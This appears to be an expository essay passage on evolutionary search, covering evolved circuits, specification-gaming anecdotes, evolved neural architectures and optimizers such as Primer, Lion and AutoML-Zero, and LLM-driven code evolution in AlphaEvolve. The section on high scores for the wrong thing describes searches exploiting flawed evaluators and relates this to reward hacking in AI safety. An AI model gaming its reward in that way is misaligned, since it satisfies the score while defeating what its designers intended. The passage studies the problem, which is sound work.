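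These programs had, in effect, evolved a detector for the test, entirely inside a computer. Bird and Layzell could reply that Ofria had supplied the inputs and only their use was new. But the evolved radio also used things that people had put in the room, so the difference is one of degree. A laboratory contains an enormous number of physical effects that nobody has listed, while a simulation contains only what follows from its code. People often fail to foresee what follows, so simulations can still produce new uses for what is there.

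### Circuits tied to one chip

Thompson's circuit tolerated some change in temperature, though an engineer might object that it is useless as a product because it depends on the quirks of one chip and the conditions in one room. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C range it had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows, the output was wrong for a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues describe a more fragile circuit, which worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and exploited peculiarities of the chip.

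Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

Moving a circuit to another chip can have far worse effects, as Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) found in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. They first loaded a simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. Then they evolved an oscillator on one chip and tried it on three others. Two gave no output, and the third gave a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several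 minutes, until it had warmed up.

Even at room temperature, this oscillator's frequency varied by up to 100 Hz. The evaluator had only counted pulses over one second, so a circuit could reach the target count without spacing the pulses evenly.

Thompson proposed to fix this by changing the evaluator. He planned to test every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on how well it worked across all of them. A trick that worked on only one chip would then score poorly. The chips could run in parallel, so the extra tests would not slow the search. Thompson's *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) developed the idea into an apparatus called the Evolvatron, which exposed circuits to a controlled range of conditions during evolution. Thompson and Layzell (2000) continued the work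 in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*.

Each condition added under this remedy removes some of the physical effects that selection can use, and those effects are the reason for testing on real hardware. According to Whitley and colleagues, most researchers now evolve circuits in simulation because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a device. For some purposes, though, dependence on one chip is harmless. Whitley and colleagues cite work by Takahashi and others (2006), who adjusted the clock timing of individual chips after manufacture to compensate for each chip's own defects.

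Another reason few people followed Thompson was that the manufacturer discontinued his type of chip, and its successors had encrypted or undocumented configuration formats. Researchers could return to the method after others had worked out the format of a newer chip, the Lattice iCE40. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports an evolved tone discriminator on that chip, so Thompson's result does not depend on a single device from the 1990s.

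### High scores for the wrong thing

The evolved radio exploited its score as well as its surroundings, because the experimenters wanted an oscillator but amplified noise also scored well. Lehman and colleagues think such gaps between score and intention are probably the most common source of surprise in the field. They sort their 32 anecdotes into four categories: badly specified objectives, exploited bugs, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and unexpected similarities to biology. Four examples from the first category follow.

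| What people wanted | What evolution could vary | What the evaluator measured | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures that move across land | Bodies made of blocks, and the networks that moved them | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over |
| A sorting program without its bug | The program's code | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
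| Networks that learn which objects are poisonous | The network | Whether it ate the right objects | Networks that ate every other object, because food and poison alternated |
| A stable new arrangement of carbon atoms | The arrangement | Energy, according to a physics model | All the atoms at the same point |

Peter Krcah's attempt to evolve jumping creatures shows how hard it can be to write a score that rewards only the intended behaviour. Krcah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before, which looked like a breakthrough, and Krcah discovered the problem only by watching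 them move. They were long poles with heavy blocks on top, and they toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

Krcah's simulator measured the objective correctly, but the objective was wrong. Robert Feldt had the opposite problem in 1997, when he evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The score sensibly rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, but the simulator stored forces as numbers of limited size, and a number that was too large rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded an enormous braking force as zero and gave the program a perfect score.

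Krcah had to rewrite the objective, while Feldt's objective was sound but his evaluator needed repair. In both cases the search worked as intended, unlike a search with a deceptive objective, which fails to reach the highest-scoring designs. Lehman and colleagues note that a loophole is often simpler than the intended solution. For example, a tower that stands still needs no coordinated movement, so mutation is likely to produce one before it produces a good jumper. They also relate these cases to reward hacking in AI safety, where a system gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

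Fixing one gap may only expose another. After the physicists corrected the carbon model to stop atoms from sharing a point, the search found low-energy arrangements that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Other fixes worked. Karl Sims, who evolved the falling creatures, gave each body time to settle before measuring its speed, and then evolved creatures that walked.

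No one knows how often evolved designs surprise their makers. Lehman and colleagues write that their anecdotes show how common such surprises are, but a selection of the best stories can't support that claim. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, which gave people a reason to send in their most striking case.

Ordinary papers have the opposite bias. They usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out the failed objectives and software bugs that came before it, so readers would underestimate how often runs go wrong. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers next. A survey would still rely on people's own reports of surprise, but it could include researchers who were never surprised.

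### The winning designs were there from the start

Thompson's 1,800 bits allow about 10⁵⁴² configurations of the chip, and the whole run tested at most 250,000. If someone had typed in the winning string on the first day, the chip would have told the two tones apart under the same conditions. The antenna's commands, the radio's switch settings and the sorting program's code were also possible genotypes before their runs began, so the encodings already allowed all of these designs, even though people didn't expect them.

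Nor did the search create the chip's capacitance or the radio waves in the laboratory. It found settings that made use of them.

People would have needed different kinds of knowledge to foresee these results. Feldt could have found the overflow by reading the simulator's code closely. Predicting Thompson's circuit would have required knowing the electrical behaviour of that particular piece of silicon in more detail than anyone did. The physics of the antenna was well understood, but there were far too many possible wire shapes to check. None of this knowledge would have enlarged the search space. When NASA's new orbit required an antenna that the four-armed encoding couldn't express, the engineers had to write another encoding, because further evolution in the old one couldn't have produced it.

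## What has evolution added to the design of neural networks and learning algorithms?

An evolved circuit can use physical effects that its genotype doesn't encode. A neural network is a calculation, so there is much less outside the encoding for evolution to use, and what an evolved network can contain depends heavily on the parts people supply. Four well-known experiments by researchers at Google are useful to compare because they used nearly the same evolutionary algorithm with very different parts. One arranged ready-made layers, two edited a working human design, and one started with empty programs and school-level mathematical operations.

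### Arranging ready-made layers

Neural architecture search is an automatic search for a neural network's layout, meaning the operations its layers perform and the connections between them. Each candidate needs training before the evaluator can score it.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) evolved networks that classify images. It used the search space from an earlier project, NASNet, in which every network is a stack of modules called cells. Normal cells keep the image at the same size, and reduction cells shrink it. All the normal cells in a network are identical, and so are the reduction cells, so the search only has to design one of each.

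A cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and performs five steps. Each step takes two of the cell's inputs or earlier results, applies an operation to each and adds the outputs. The eight operations include several convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, and pooling, which replaces each patch with its average or its largest value. One kind of mutation changes where a step gets an input, and another replaces an operation. These choices allow about 3 × 10²⁹ genotypes, although many describe the same network. People had already decided how the cells stack, and they set their number and width by hand.

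The run kept 100 networks. In each cycle, the program drew 25 at random, mutated a copy of the most accurate one, trained the copy and added it to the population. It then removed the oldest network, however accurate, whereas the usual rule removes the worst network in the sample.

Real and colleagues think their ageing rule helps because training is noisy, so a layout can score well once by luck. Under the usual rule, a lucky network can stay for the whole run and fill the population with its children. A layout survives ageing only if its descendants inherit it, and each descendant is trained from scratch, so the layout must score well repeatedly. Ageing did better in an artificial test where noise was the only difficulty, which fits this explanation. The program kept a record of every network it tested, so it could still return the best one after removing it from the population.

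The search tested 20,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, using 450 graphics processors for about seven days. The researchers then enlarged the best design, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 82.8% of the test photographs correctly. At a similar size, the best hand-designed network in their comparison scored 81.5%, and two networks found by other automatic methods scored 82.7% and 82.9%. The researchers themselves then made AmoebaNet-A more than five times larger, which raised its score by 1.1 points to 83.9%, a record at the time.

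The evolved cells arranged familiar operations in a new way. Real and colleagues noticed that unusually many connections led into a cell's output, and further tests confirmed that this raised accuracy. Human designers had already found the same with the ResNeXt network. The encoding also could not express attention, the central operation in the Transformer networks that later did better on images. Chen, Liang and colleagues reported in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) that a hand-designed vision Transformer had reached 90.45% accuracy after training on far more images.

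### Random networks from the same kind of space

If most designs in a search space are good, finding a good one is little evidence that the search method works. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) therefore recommends comparing a search method with both random sampling, which picks one network without testing any, and random search, which tests many and keeps the best. It notes that many papers include neither comparison.

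Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, ran a random search that stopped training weak candidates early. On CIFAR-10 it found a network with a 2.85% error rate, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method that uses reinforcement learning. DARTS, a more recent method, still beat this baseline. They then tried a random search in which all candidates share one set of weights, which greatly reduces the computation needed for testing. This search roughly matched DARTS on images and set a record for architecture search on a standard language task.

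This does not show that random search would have found AmoebaNet-A. Neither ENAS nor DARTS is evolutionary, and the comparison used the DARTS cell space, which is related to the NASNet space. Real and colleagues ran evolution and random search five times each, and evolution found more accurate networks. Li and Talwalkar call that comparison thorough but object that its random search didn't use early stopping on weak candidates, which would have let it test far more networks. The objection is fair, though early stopping would also have reduced the compute needed for the evolutionary search.

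*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the networks found by the search method were less accurate on average than networks picked at random from the same space. NSGANET, the only evolutionary method among the eight, did worse than random sampling on CIFAR-10 but better on the other four datasets, by up to 2%.

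Further experiments on CIFAR-10, most of them in the DARTS space, show what made the difference there.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best search method against random sampling | 0.69 points |
| Best of 214 random networks against the worst | 1.38 points |
| Usual operations against a deliberately poor set | 0.18 points |
| Same network trained twice from different random seeds | 0.13 points on average |
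| Most elaborate training procedure against the simplest | over 3 points |

All 214 random networks scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. With the best training procedure, the best of eight random networks came within 0.25 points of the record at the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training procedure matters most, followed by the hand-designed arrangement of cells, and then the operations a search puts inside them. In such a space, experts determine most of a network's accuracy before the search begins.

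### Editing the Transformer

The Transformer, published in 2017, underlies most large language models. Its attention layers let each position in a text use information from other positions, and its feed-forward layers then process each position separately.

In 2019, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le evolved a variant of the Transformer, the Evolved Transformer. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) calls it the pioneering use of architecture search on Transformers. The search used 200 of Google's TPU chips and cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). That paper's own method, which uses gradients instead of evolution, cost about $1,250 per search and did slightly better in three out of four runs.

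The next search, described in *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), built programs from much smaller parts, such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these basic operations, but a program could build it from them. Of the random programs as long as the Transformer's own, 78% failed within five minutes of training because their numbers became unstable. The first generation therefore consisted of copies of the Transformer, divided into subprograms for attention, normalization and other functions, which mutation could edit.

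The search trained each candidate for a limited time and scored it by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Because the limit was on time rather than training steps, a change that slowed each step could still score better if it reduced the number of steps needed by enough. The search tested about 25,000 programs with networks of around 35 million weights.

The winning program contained many changes, but So and colleagues found that two accounted for most of the gain. The first squares the output of the ReLU function, max(0, x), which feed-forward layers apply to their intermediate values. An input of 3 therefore becomes 9, while −2 still becomes 0. The second adds a small convolution to the attention layers, mixing the values at each position with those at the two positions before it. Most of the other changes helped only sometimes or not at all. For example, multiplying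 some values by −1.12 made no meaningful difference, and sharing weights between two parts of the attention layer generally made the model worse.

With 537 million weights, Primer matched the original version of Google's T5 model using 4.2 times less training compute. It needed half the compute to match a Transformer that already included several later human improvements. At 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third of the compute of a model similar to a small GPT-3. But it only matched the improved Transformer on a different kind of language task, in which a model fills in missing words.

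Squaring a ReLU takes one line of code, and researchers had studied such functions before, but So and colleagues believe they were the first to show that it helps Transformers. It is closely related to a layer designed by people, which multiplies two separate sets of values, one of them after a ReLU. If both sets use the same weights, the result is a squared ReLU. The evolutionary search tried this simple, neglected option in the right place, and the researchers then found it among the useless changes.

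The squared ReLU, which evolution found in networks of 35 million weights, is still used in models at least several hundred times larger. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA reports using it in an open language model with 31.6 billion weights. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) scales up Nano's architecture, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses Super's architecture with 550 billion weights, so both probably use the function too. NVIDIA also built the smaller of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) by training Nano's base model further.

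### Editing AdamW

An optimizer is the rule that changes a network's weights during training, based on the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the error. The standard optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (m, the momentum) and one of their squares (v). It moves the weight in proportion to m/√v, so it takes smaller steps when the gradients keep changing direction. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

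Chen and colleagues wrote AdamW as a short program and started with a population of 1,000 copies. Mutations could insert, delete or alter a line, using 45 common mathematical functions. The researchers evaluated each program by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. As a baseline, they also tested more than two million random programs, and the best was far worse than AdamW. Evolving only AdamW's constants, with four times the computing budget, also gave worse results than the full search, which shows that changing the program's structure brought improvements that tuning could not.

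A program that does well on a 20-minute task may do poorly on a large one. In many runs, programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on tasks about 500 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and dropped those that failed to beat the baseline.

The program they chose had changed AdamW's central division. Instead of dividing the momentum by the square root of v, it divided the momentum by its own size, √(m²), which leaves only +1 or −1. It had also turned v into a second store of momentum. The rest included an arcsine, a clipping step and a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program never used. The researchers deleted these, merged the two stores and replaced the division with a sign function. They named the result Lion. For a weight w with gradient g and momentum m, it works in three steps:

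1. Blend the momentum with the new gradient: c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
2. Change the weight: w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw).
3. Update the momentum: m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g.

Here η is the learning rate, λ sets the weight decay, and the usual values of β₁ and β₂ are 0.9 and 0.99. Suppose m is 0.02 and the next gradient is −0.3. The blend is 0.018 − 0.03 = −0.012, so Lion raises the weight by η (ignoring weight decay). The stored momentum falls only to 0.0168, so a single large gradient can reverse the current step without erasing the influence of earlier gradients.

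Hand-designed optimizers had used signs since at least 1993, but none of those Chen and colleagues compared with Lion updated momentum the way it does. They point out that some earlier automatic searches could not have found Lion because their encodings fixed how an optimizer tracks momentum. The search also found programs that resembled existing hand-designed optimizers, and the researchers picked Lion partly because it was simple.

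Lion stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two. In the original experiments, it raised vision Transformers' accuracy on ImageNet by up to two percentage points, and Google has used it in its system for predicting clicks on search ads. The results on language were less impressive. Lion sped up training on two smaller collections of text, but Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity on the largest one. The models trained with Lion did do slightly better on later tests.

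Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned each of eleven optimizers separately and trained language models with up to 1.2 billion weights. Lion was sometimes slightly faster than AdamW and at most 5% slower, but it fell further behind as models grew. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a comparison that gives both the same value puts one of them at a disadvantage. Changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely used recipe made training up to twice as fast, enough to account for many of the improvements claimed for new optimizers.

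The fastest optimizers in that comparison, Muon and Soap, were human designs that treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. According to *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Muon came out of contests to train a small language model as quickly as possible. How much it helps is disputed. Wen and colleagues found that its advantage over AdamW shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that it is roughly twice as efficient on models with several billion weights, and notes that the Kimi K2 language models use it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) says that Adam-style optimizers remain the most common choice for training language models. Lion, which evolved from AdamW, still saves memory but has not replaced it.

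### Starting from an empty program

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) also removed the human starting point by making every program in the first generation empty. The programs had to do everything a learning algorithm does, including setting up a model, making predictions and improving them.

The programs were built from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, applied to single numbers, vectors and matrices. The list left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Each program had three parts, called Setup, Predict and Learn. The evaluator ran Setup once, then went through the training examples one at a time, running Predict on each example and Learn after revealing the correct answer. It then scored the program by running Predict alone on new examples.

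Selection used the same ageing rule as AmoebaNet. A mutation inserted or removed an instruction, changed one of its inputs or outputs, or replaced a whole part of the program with random instructions. The tasks were tiny, and the software recognized programs that behaved the same as ones it had already tested, so one processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. At that speed, 10,000 cores can test 10¹² programs in 3 to 14 hours, whereas AmoebaNet's search tested 20,000 networks in a week.

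The search needed this speed because good programs were rare. Even for very simple problems, such as fitting a straight-line relationship, an acceptable program could be as rare as one in 10¹². The researchers measured this in an easier version of the search, which allowed only the operations a known solution needs and fixed the program at the right length. On the easiest problem, one random program in 10⁷ was acceptable, and evolution was about five times as efficient as random search. Evolution's advantage grew as the problems got harder, and random search found nothing once the data came from a neural network.

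That last problem produced the best-known result. The researchers generated data with small two-layer networks and searched for programs that could learn to imitate them. When the evaluator used only one network, evolution wrote that network's weights directly into the program. When it used many, up to 100, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learned. Its Predict part multiplied the input by a weight matrix, applied a ReLU and combined the results with a second set of weights. Its Learn part computed the error, propagated it back through both layers and corrected the weights. Evolution had assembled gradient descent on a two-layer network without being given derivatives.

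The experiment made the search much easier by allowing only the operations that two-layer networks use, fixing the program's length, and using data generated by such a network. The next experiment dropped these aids. Programs could be any length and use any of up to 58 operations in each part, and they had to tell apart pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10, such as two kinds of animal or vehicle.

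In 13 of 20 runs, the best evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes it had not seen. The researchers tuned the constants of the best program and tested it on full-size images, where it scored 84.06%. The two-layer network scored 82.22% after tuning with as much computing time as the whole search had used. The evolved program also scored higher than the network on three other sets of images.

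Unlike an ordinary neural network, this program multiplied pairs of input values together and weighted each product using a matrix W. It added random noise u to the input x to get one vector, a = x + u, subtracted the noise to get another, b = x − u, and output aᵀWb. It calculated the correct gradient for W and scaled it to length one, so every correction was the same size. It used the sum of all the weight matrices it had held during training for its final predictions, which for classification has the same effect as averaging them.

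The way the program did the averaging depended on the order in which the evaluator called the program's parts. At the end of Predict, the program replaced the working weights with the sum, and at the start of Learn it restored them. The two parts alternated during training, so the swap had no effect. During the final test, the evaluator never ran Learn, so the sum stayed in place. The program could therefore use different weights for training and testing, although nobody had provided a way to do this.

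People had already invented all of these techniques separately. Weight averaging goes back to at least 1992, and normalized gradients are common in optimization. The researchers also started evolution from the two-layer network under different training conditions. Evolution added noise inside the network in 8 of 30 runs with very few training examples, and in none of 30 runs with ten times as many. It made the learning rate fall during training in all 30 runs with little training time, compared with 3 of 30 with more time. Both techniques are standard ways to handle those conditions.

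In a third result, from a task with ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 programs calculated their learning rate from the average of their own weights, while none of the 30 in the comparison group did. Real and colleagues say they don't know why this happens.

The search began with nothing in its programs, but people had still fixed a good deal around them:

- the division into Setup, Predict and Learn, and the order in which the evaluator ran them
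- learning from labelled examples, one at a time
- the 65 operations and the kinds of memory they could use
- a standard final step that turned each output into a probability
- the tasks, the amount of training data and the way of scoring
- the mutations, the selection rule and the computing budget.

Some of these choices ruled out important techniques. The programs could not express convolutions, which image networks depend on, or methods that compare several examples at once. They also had no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately. Afterwards, people stripped out useless instructions, tested which of the remaining ones mattered and sometimes rewrote lines in which a constant worked only by coincidence on the original tasks.

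### Later searches

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also used evolution to search for optimizers and found another sign-based update. Unlike Lion, this update keeps some of Adam's adaptive terms. It replaces Adam's correction for the first few steps with a low initial learning rate, which has a similar effect. The paper treats the agreement with Lion as independent evidence for sign-based updates. The *AutoML-Zero* program that normalized its gradients also ignored their overall size, so three searches have found some version of this idea. But the 2025 search trained each model for only 500 steps, and an advantage in short runs can shrink in long ones, as Lion's did.

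*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes evolving an optimizer "from zero". The optimizers are search algorithms that a trained neural network steers, for problems where no gradient is available. "Zero" here is a simple but complete software project, with a network, a search method, training code and tests, which agents built on language models then edit. This starting point is much closer to Lion's than to an empty program. Yu and colleagues report that after 100 rounds of editing, the evolved versions beat the best existing methods on three kinds of problem.

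*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) used a method based on NEAT to connect small language models into pipelines that write computer programs, but evolution added almost nothing. Evolution could choose the models, select prompts from a fixed list, add an optional error-analysis step and repeat the correction stages. It mostly rediscovered a loop that McAndrews had already built by hand, in which one model writes the code, the computer runs it and a model corrects the errors. The best evolved pipeline solved an average of 98.2 of 164 problems, compared with 94.0 for the loop. McAndrews does not count this as a clear gain because the spread between runs was about three problems. A small model specialized in code solved 133.6 on its own.

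The encoding made this outcome likely because it allowed only chains of one to three such loops. McAndrews had tried freer arrangements first and found them unstable. The scores were also noisy. Testing each pipeline only once inflated the results by 5–7%, because selection favoured pipelines that had scored well by luck. The ageing rule was meant to reduce this problem.

### Do larger parts give surer gains and less novelty?

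The four Google experiments only partly support the intuition that ready-made parts lead to reliable but unoriginal improvements, while elementary parts lead to riskier and more original ones.

| Search | Parts | Starting point | Random designs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet | Convolutions and pooling in fixed cells | Random networks | Nearly all good in a similar space | 1.3 points above the best hand design of similar size |
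| Primer | Basic operations on arrays | The Transformer | 78% fail within five minutes | Half the training compute of an improved Transformer |
| Lion | 45 mathematical functions | AdamW | Best of two million far worse than AdamW | Less memory, about the same speed on language |
| AutoML-Zero | 65 school-level operations | Empty programs | As few as one in 10¹² acceptable | 1.8 points above a two-layer network |

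Building from large parts makes a good design almost certain, but the search itself may add little. In the DARTS space, a network picked at random was nearly as good as one found by a search that used a lot of computation, and McAndrews's pipelines gained little over the version built by hand. Evolution contributed more when the parts were smaller, since random search failed completely with the parts used for Lion and for the harder AutoML-Zero problems.

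Primer's gain was among the largest, although its parts were much smaller than AmoebaNet's. This is probably because its search began with the Transformer, a design that already worked, and could look for improvements one change at a time. Starting with AdamW gave Lion's search the same advantage. Evolution could therefore use small parts on realistic models without first rediscovering how to build one.

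Smaller parts also made more novelty possible. AmoebaNet's mutations could not change what a convolution does, while Primer's search could rewrite the inside of a layer. But AutoML-Zero, the freest search, mostly found techniques that people already knew. One reason may be that its tasks were small enough for familiar methods to be the best answers.

Another possible reason is that people recognize familiar ideas more easily. Real and colleagues looked for pieces of code that kept reappearing, then removed them or added them to other programs to see whether they helped. A piece that matches a known technique already has a name and an explanation. The learning rate that depends on a program's own weights had neither, and it may be the most original thing the search produced.

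## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

AutoML-Zero had to test enormous numbers of programs because most random changes to a program make it useless. A language model is trained on a great deal of working code, so the changes it proposes make sense far more often. In code evolution, the model writes the varied copies, while scoring and selection work much as before. The search needs far fewer candidates, but its results now also depend on the model's training data and on the prompt, the instructions given to the model.

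### From simulated robots to cap sets

Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and four colleagues used a language model to mutate programs for simulated robots in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), an early example of this approach. Earlier genetic programming relied on mutation rules that people wrote by hand. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues point out that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of a problem.

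Google DeepMind's FunSearch followed in 2023. It evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, and its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three on a line, counting lines that wrap around at the edges. With two coordinates there are nine points and the largest cap set has four, but the largest size soon becomes very hard to find as coordinates are added. FunSearch discovered new constructions by evolving a function that builds a cap set. Such an example proves that a cap set of that size exists, but not that there is no larger one, although Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, say that FunSearch solved the cap set problem.

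### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can evolve hundreds of lines of code at once. The user supplies a complete program, which may be very crude, and an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Comments in the program mark the blocks that may change, and the rest stays fixed. The system then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a parent from a database of scored programs, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
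2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores, general instructions and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. Send the prompt to a language model, which returns a list of edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent and gives its replacement.
4. Apply the edits and run the evaluator on the new program.
5. Store the new program in the database with its scores.

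Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt includes an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The model's output describes the network as too small, doubles its blocks of layers from three to six, and replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW. A random mutation would almost never make two such changes at once and leave a program that runs.

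The database borrows from MAP-Elites, so it keeps varied programs as well as the best ones. The evaluator can test in stages and drop weak programs early. The original system used two Gemini models, a fast one for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.

To test whether the evolution mattered, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. The results were worse on both problems they tried. Removing the background information from the prompt also worsened the results on both.

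On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer. Each program is given the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for a better one. Its score is the quality of the best object it produces. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals from the language model, compared with FunSearch's millions and AutoML-Zero's trillion programs, but this comparison overstates its efficiency because one slow call to the model can set off millions of fast tests.

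### A wider space with a stronger bias

The marked blocks can hold any program within the length and running time people allow. A language model can also replace a whole procedure and adjust every line that depends on it.

A language model that writes mutations biases the search toward code that resembles its training data. An idea that nobody has written about may be so improbable that the search never tries it, even though the search space contains it. Nobody can measure this bias precisely, whereas anyone can calculate the chance of a given change when mutation flips bits.

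The bias can help. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) note in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* that many of the best mathematical objects can be described in short, elegant code. The messy, mediocre objects where an ordinary search gets stuck often have no such description, so a search through programs may avoid them.

People still have to provide a way to score candidates automatically. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, which would rule out Schwefel's hand-built nozzles. The score can use physical measurements if a machine can take them. AlphaEvolve, for example, has timed programs on Google's own AI chips. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as simplicity, but then the score is only as reliable as that model's judgment.

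### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

The usual method of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but needs more additions. This helps with large matrices because the entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, and multiplying large blocks takes much more computation than adding them. For 4×4 matrices, using Strassen's method on 2×2 blocks and again inside each block takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

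Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a particular three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simpler tables, with one multiplication for each simpler table. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that looks for such sums by gradient descent, and evolved the program. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the entries to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact.

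AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 sizes, improved on it for 14 and fell short for two.

| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 4×4 by 4×9 | 104 | 108 |
| 6×6 by 6×6 | 153 | 156 |

The 4×4 result attracted the most attention. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. Novikov and colleagues call their method the first improvement on Strassen's in 56 years for matrices of complex numbers (which involve the square root of −1). Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention an earlier announcement of a similar result.

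The new method used complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real ones. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, objected that this largely defeats the purpose. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method could need from 50 to 144 real multiplications.

Dumas and colleagues removed this problem in work they first posted in June 2025. They used the fact that (AV)(V⁻¹B) = AB for any invertible matrix V. Building such changes into a method alters its coefficients but not its number of multiplications. They found a change that turned AlphaEvolve's complex coefficients into ordinary fractions, and the resulting method works for any kind of number that can be halved. They did the same for the 63-multiplication method in the table.

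Their version also needed 315 additions, subtractions and scalings, which would make it slow in practice. In October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues reduced these to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4×4×4⟩ algorithms into practice*. For large matrices with n rows, the method takes roughly a constant times n^2.79 operations, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method, so the constant determines how large a matrix must be before the new method needs fewer operations. The constant fell from 10.84 to 7.38, or from 7 to 5.67 if the program first converts the matrices into a special format. With conversion, the best constant they give for Strassen's method is 5. Going by these figures alone, the new version with conversion breaks even with Strassen's method at about 4,500 rows, whereas the earlier version needed nearly seven billion. Actual speed also depends on how a computer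 moves data.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

The 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve covered more than 50 other mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, all touching it. The previous record was 592, and the proven upper limit was 868. Davis complained that the team had described only the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record, which made its abilities hard to judge.

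Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, later reported on 67 problems, including those where AlphaEvolve did worse than the published results. It matched the best known answers on most and improved several. AlphaEvolve builds examples, and on many problems an example can improve only one of the two bounds on the answer. It did best when the score rose smoothly as candidates got closer to a good answer. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of the touching pairs. Thompson had also needed a score that rewarded partial progress to evolve his tone circuit.

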